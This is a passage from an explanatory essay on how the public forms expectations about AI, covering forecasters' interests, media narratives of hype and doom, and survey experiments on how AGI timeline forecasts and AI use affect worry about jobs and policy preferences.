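Sceptics and campaigners for a pause have interests too. A writer or speaker known for doubting AI would lose some of that reputation by changing sides, and some sceptics, like Brooks, sell rival products. The campaigners need people to believe that the danger is close.

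Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that exaggerated positions in the media make it harder for the public to understand AI. She sorts the prevalent narratives into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, using three questions: whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and where it is heading. Hype and doom both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful, though they sound like opposites. A reader who hears a company head and a campaigner agree on a near date for this may therefore treat them as independent sources, even though each has a reason to prefer that date.

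A forecaster's interests are a reason to check their evidence, but not enough to tell whether the forecast is wrong, as Hassabis's prediction about the Millennium Prize problems showed.

### Do flat batteries make people doubt forecasts?

Having to charge a phone every night regularly reminds people that some technology improves slowly, and they might reasonably wonder how a singularity could be near. This is a plausible explanation for some people's doubts, but no study seems to have tested it.

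Researchers could fairly easily test whether everyday frustration with technology affects when people expect human-level AI. They could ask half of a large sample about their phone's battery and the other half about something neutral, then ask everyone for a predicted date. If the battery group gave later dates, that would show that frustration has some effect, at least for a few minutes.

Charging a phone every night probably has only a small effect on what people expect of AI. People did so in 2018 too, when the median American gave human-level AI a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. In October 2025, 64% told YouGov that AI would probably be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Batteries might matter more when a survey question mentions robots or physical jobs, as the Swedish one did.

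*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the most closely related experiment, in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain used generative AI. Those who used it did not feel that their jobs were at greater risk. They also became more positive about the technology and supported progressive social policies more strongly.

Regular users are more positive as well. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the United States over the next ten years and 29% expected it to be bad. The figures were 9% and 54% among people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may make people like it, but people who already like it are also more likely to use it. The British experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who tried the technology.

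### What happens when people hear that AI is coming soon?

*Timelines to AGI*, the campaign group PauseAI's guide to forecasts, urges people to act as if AGI could arrive within months. If forecasts of early AGI frightened people into action, publicising them would be an effective way to win support for regulation.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

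UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that nearer forecast dates generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs. Nor did they increase support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those readers were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

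Surprisingly, only the message with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). People may have found that message more believable, or the result may be chance. With about 600 people in each group, one message can reach statistical significance and another just miss it even if they are equally effective.

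The experiment also can't measure the effect of years of headlines. Participants read one short text from researchers they didn't know, and in March 2024 many may have dismissed the idea that AI would replace nurses by 2026. A forecast might have more effect now that AI is more capable, or if it came from the reader's employer.

In other experiments, researchers have told people about the likely effects of automation rather than a date. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about how automation would probably affect jobs. Most had seen it as a major threat to employment, so the findings reduced their concerns. The findings also changed which policies people wanted, in opposite directions for groups with different prior beliefs.

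Information about a person's own occupation seems to have more effect on their policy views. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. Workers who feared automation were more likely to intend to retrain or switch occupations, but the information did not change those intentions.

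Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in the United States, Germany and Italy, despite the disruption people expect from it. Among their 11,418 respondents, they found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action. Because people can state an intention in a survey without acting on it, the researchers also looked at whether respondents signed real petitions on Change.org.

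Opinions about policy can still change quickly when the issue is local. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%.
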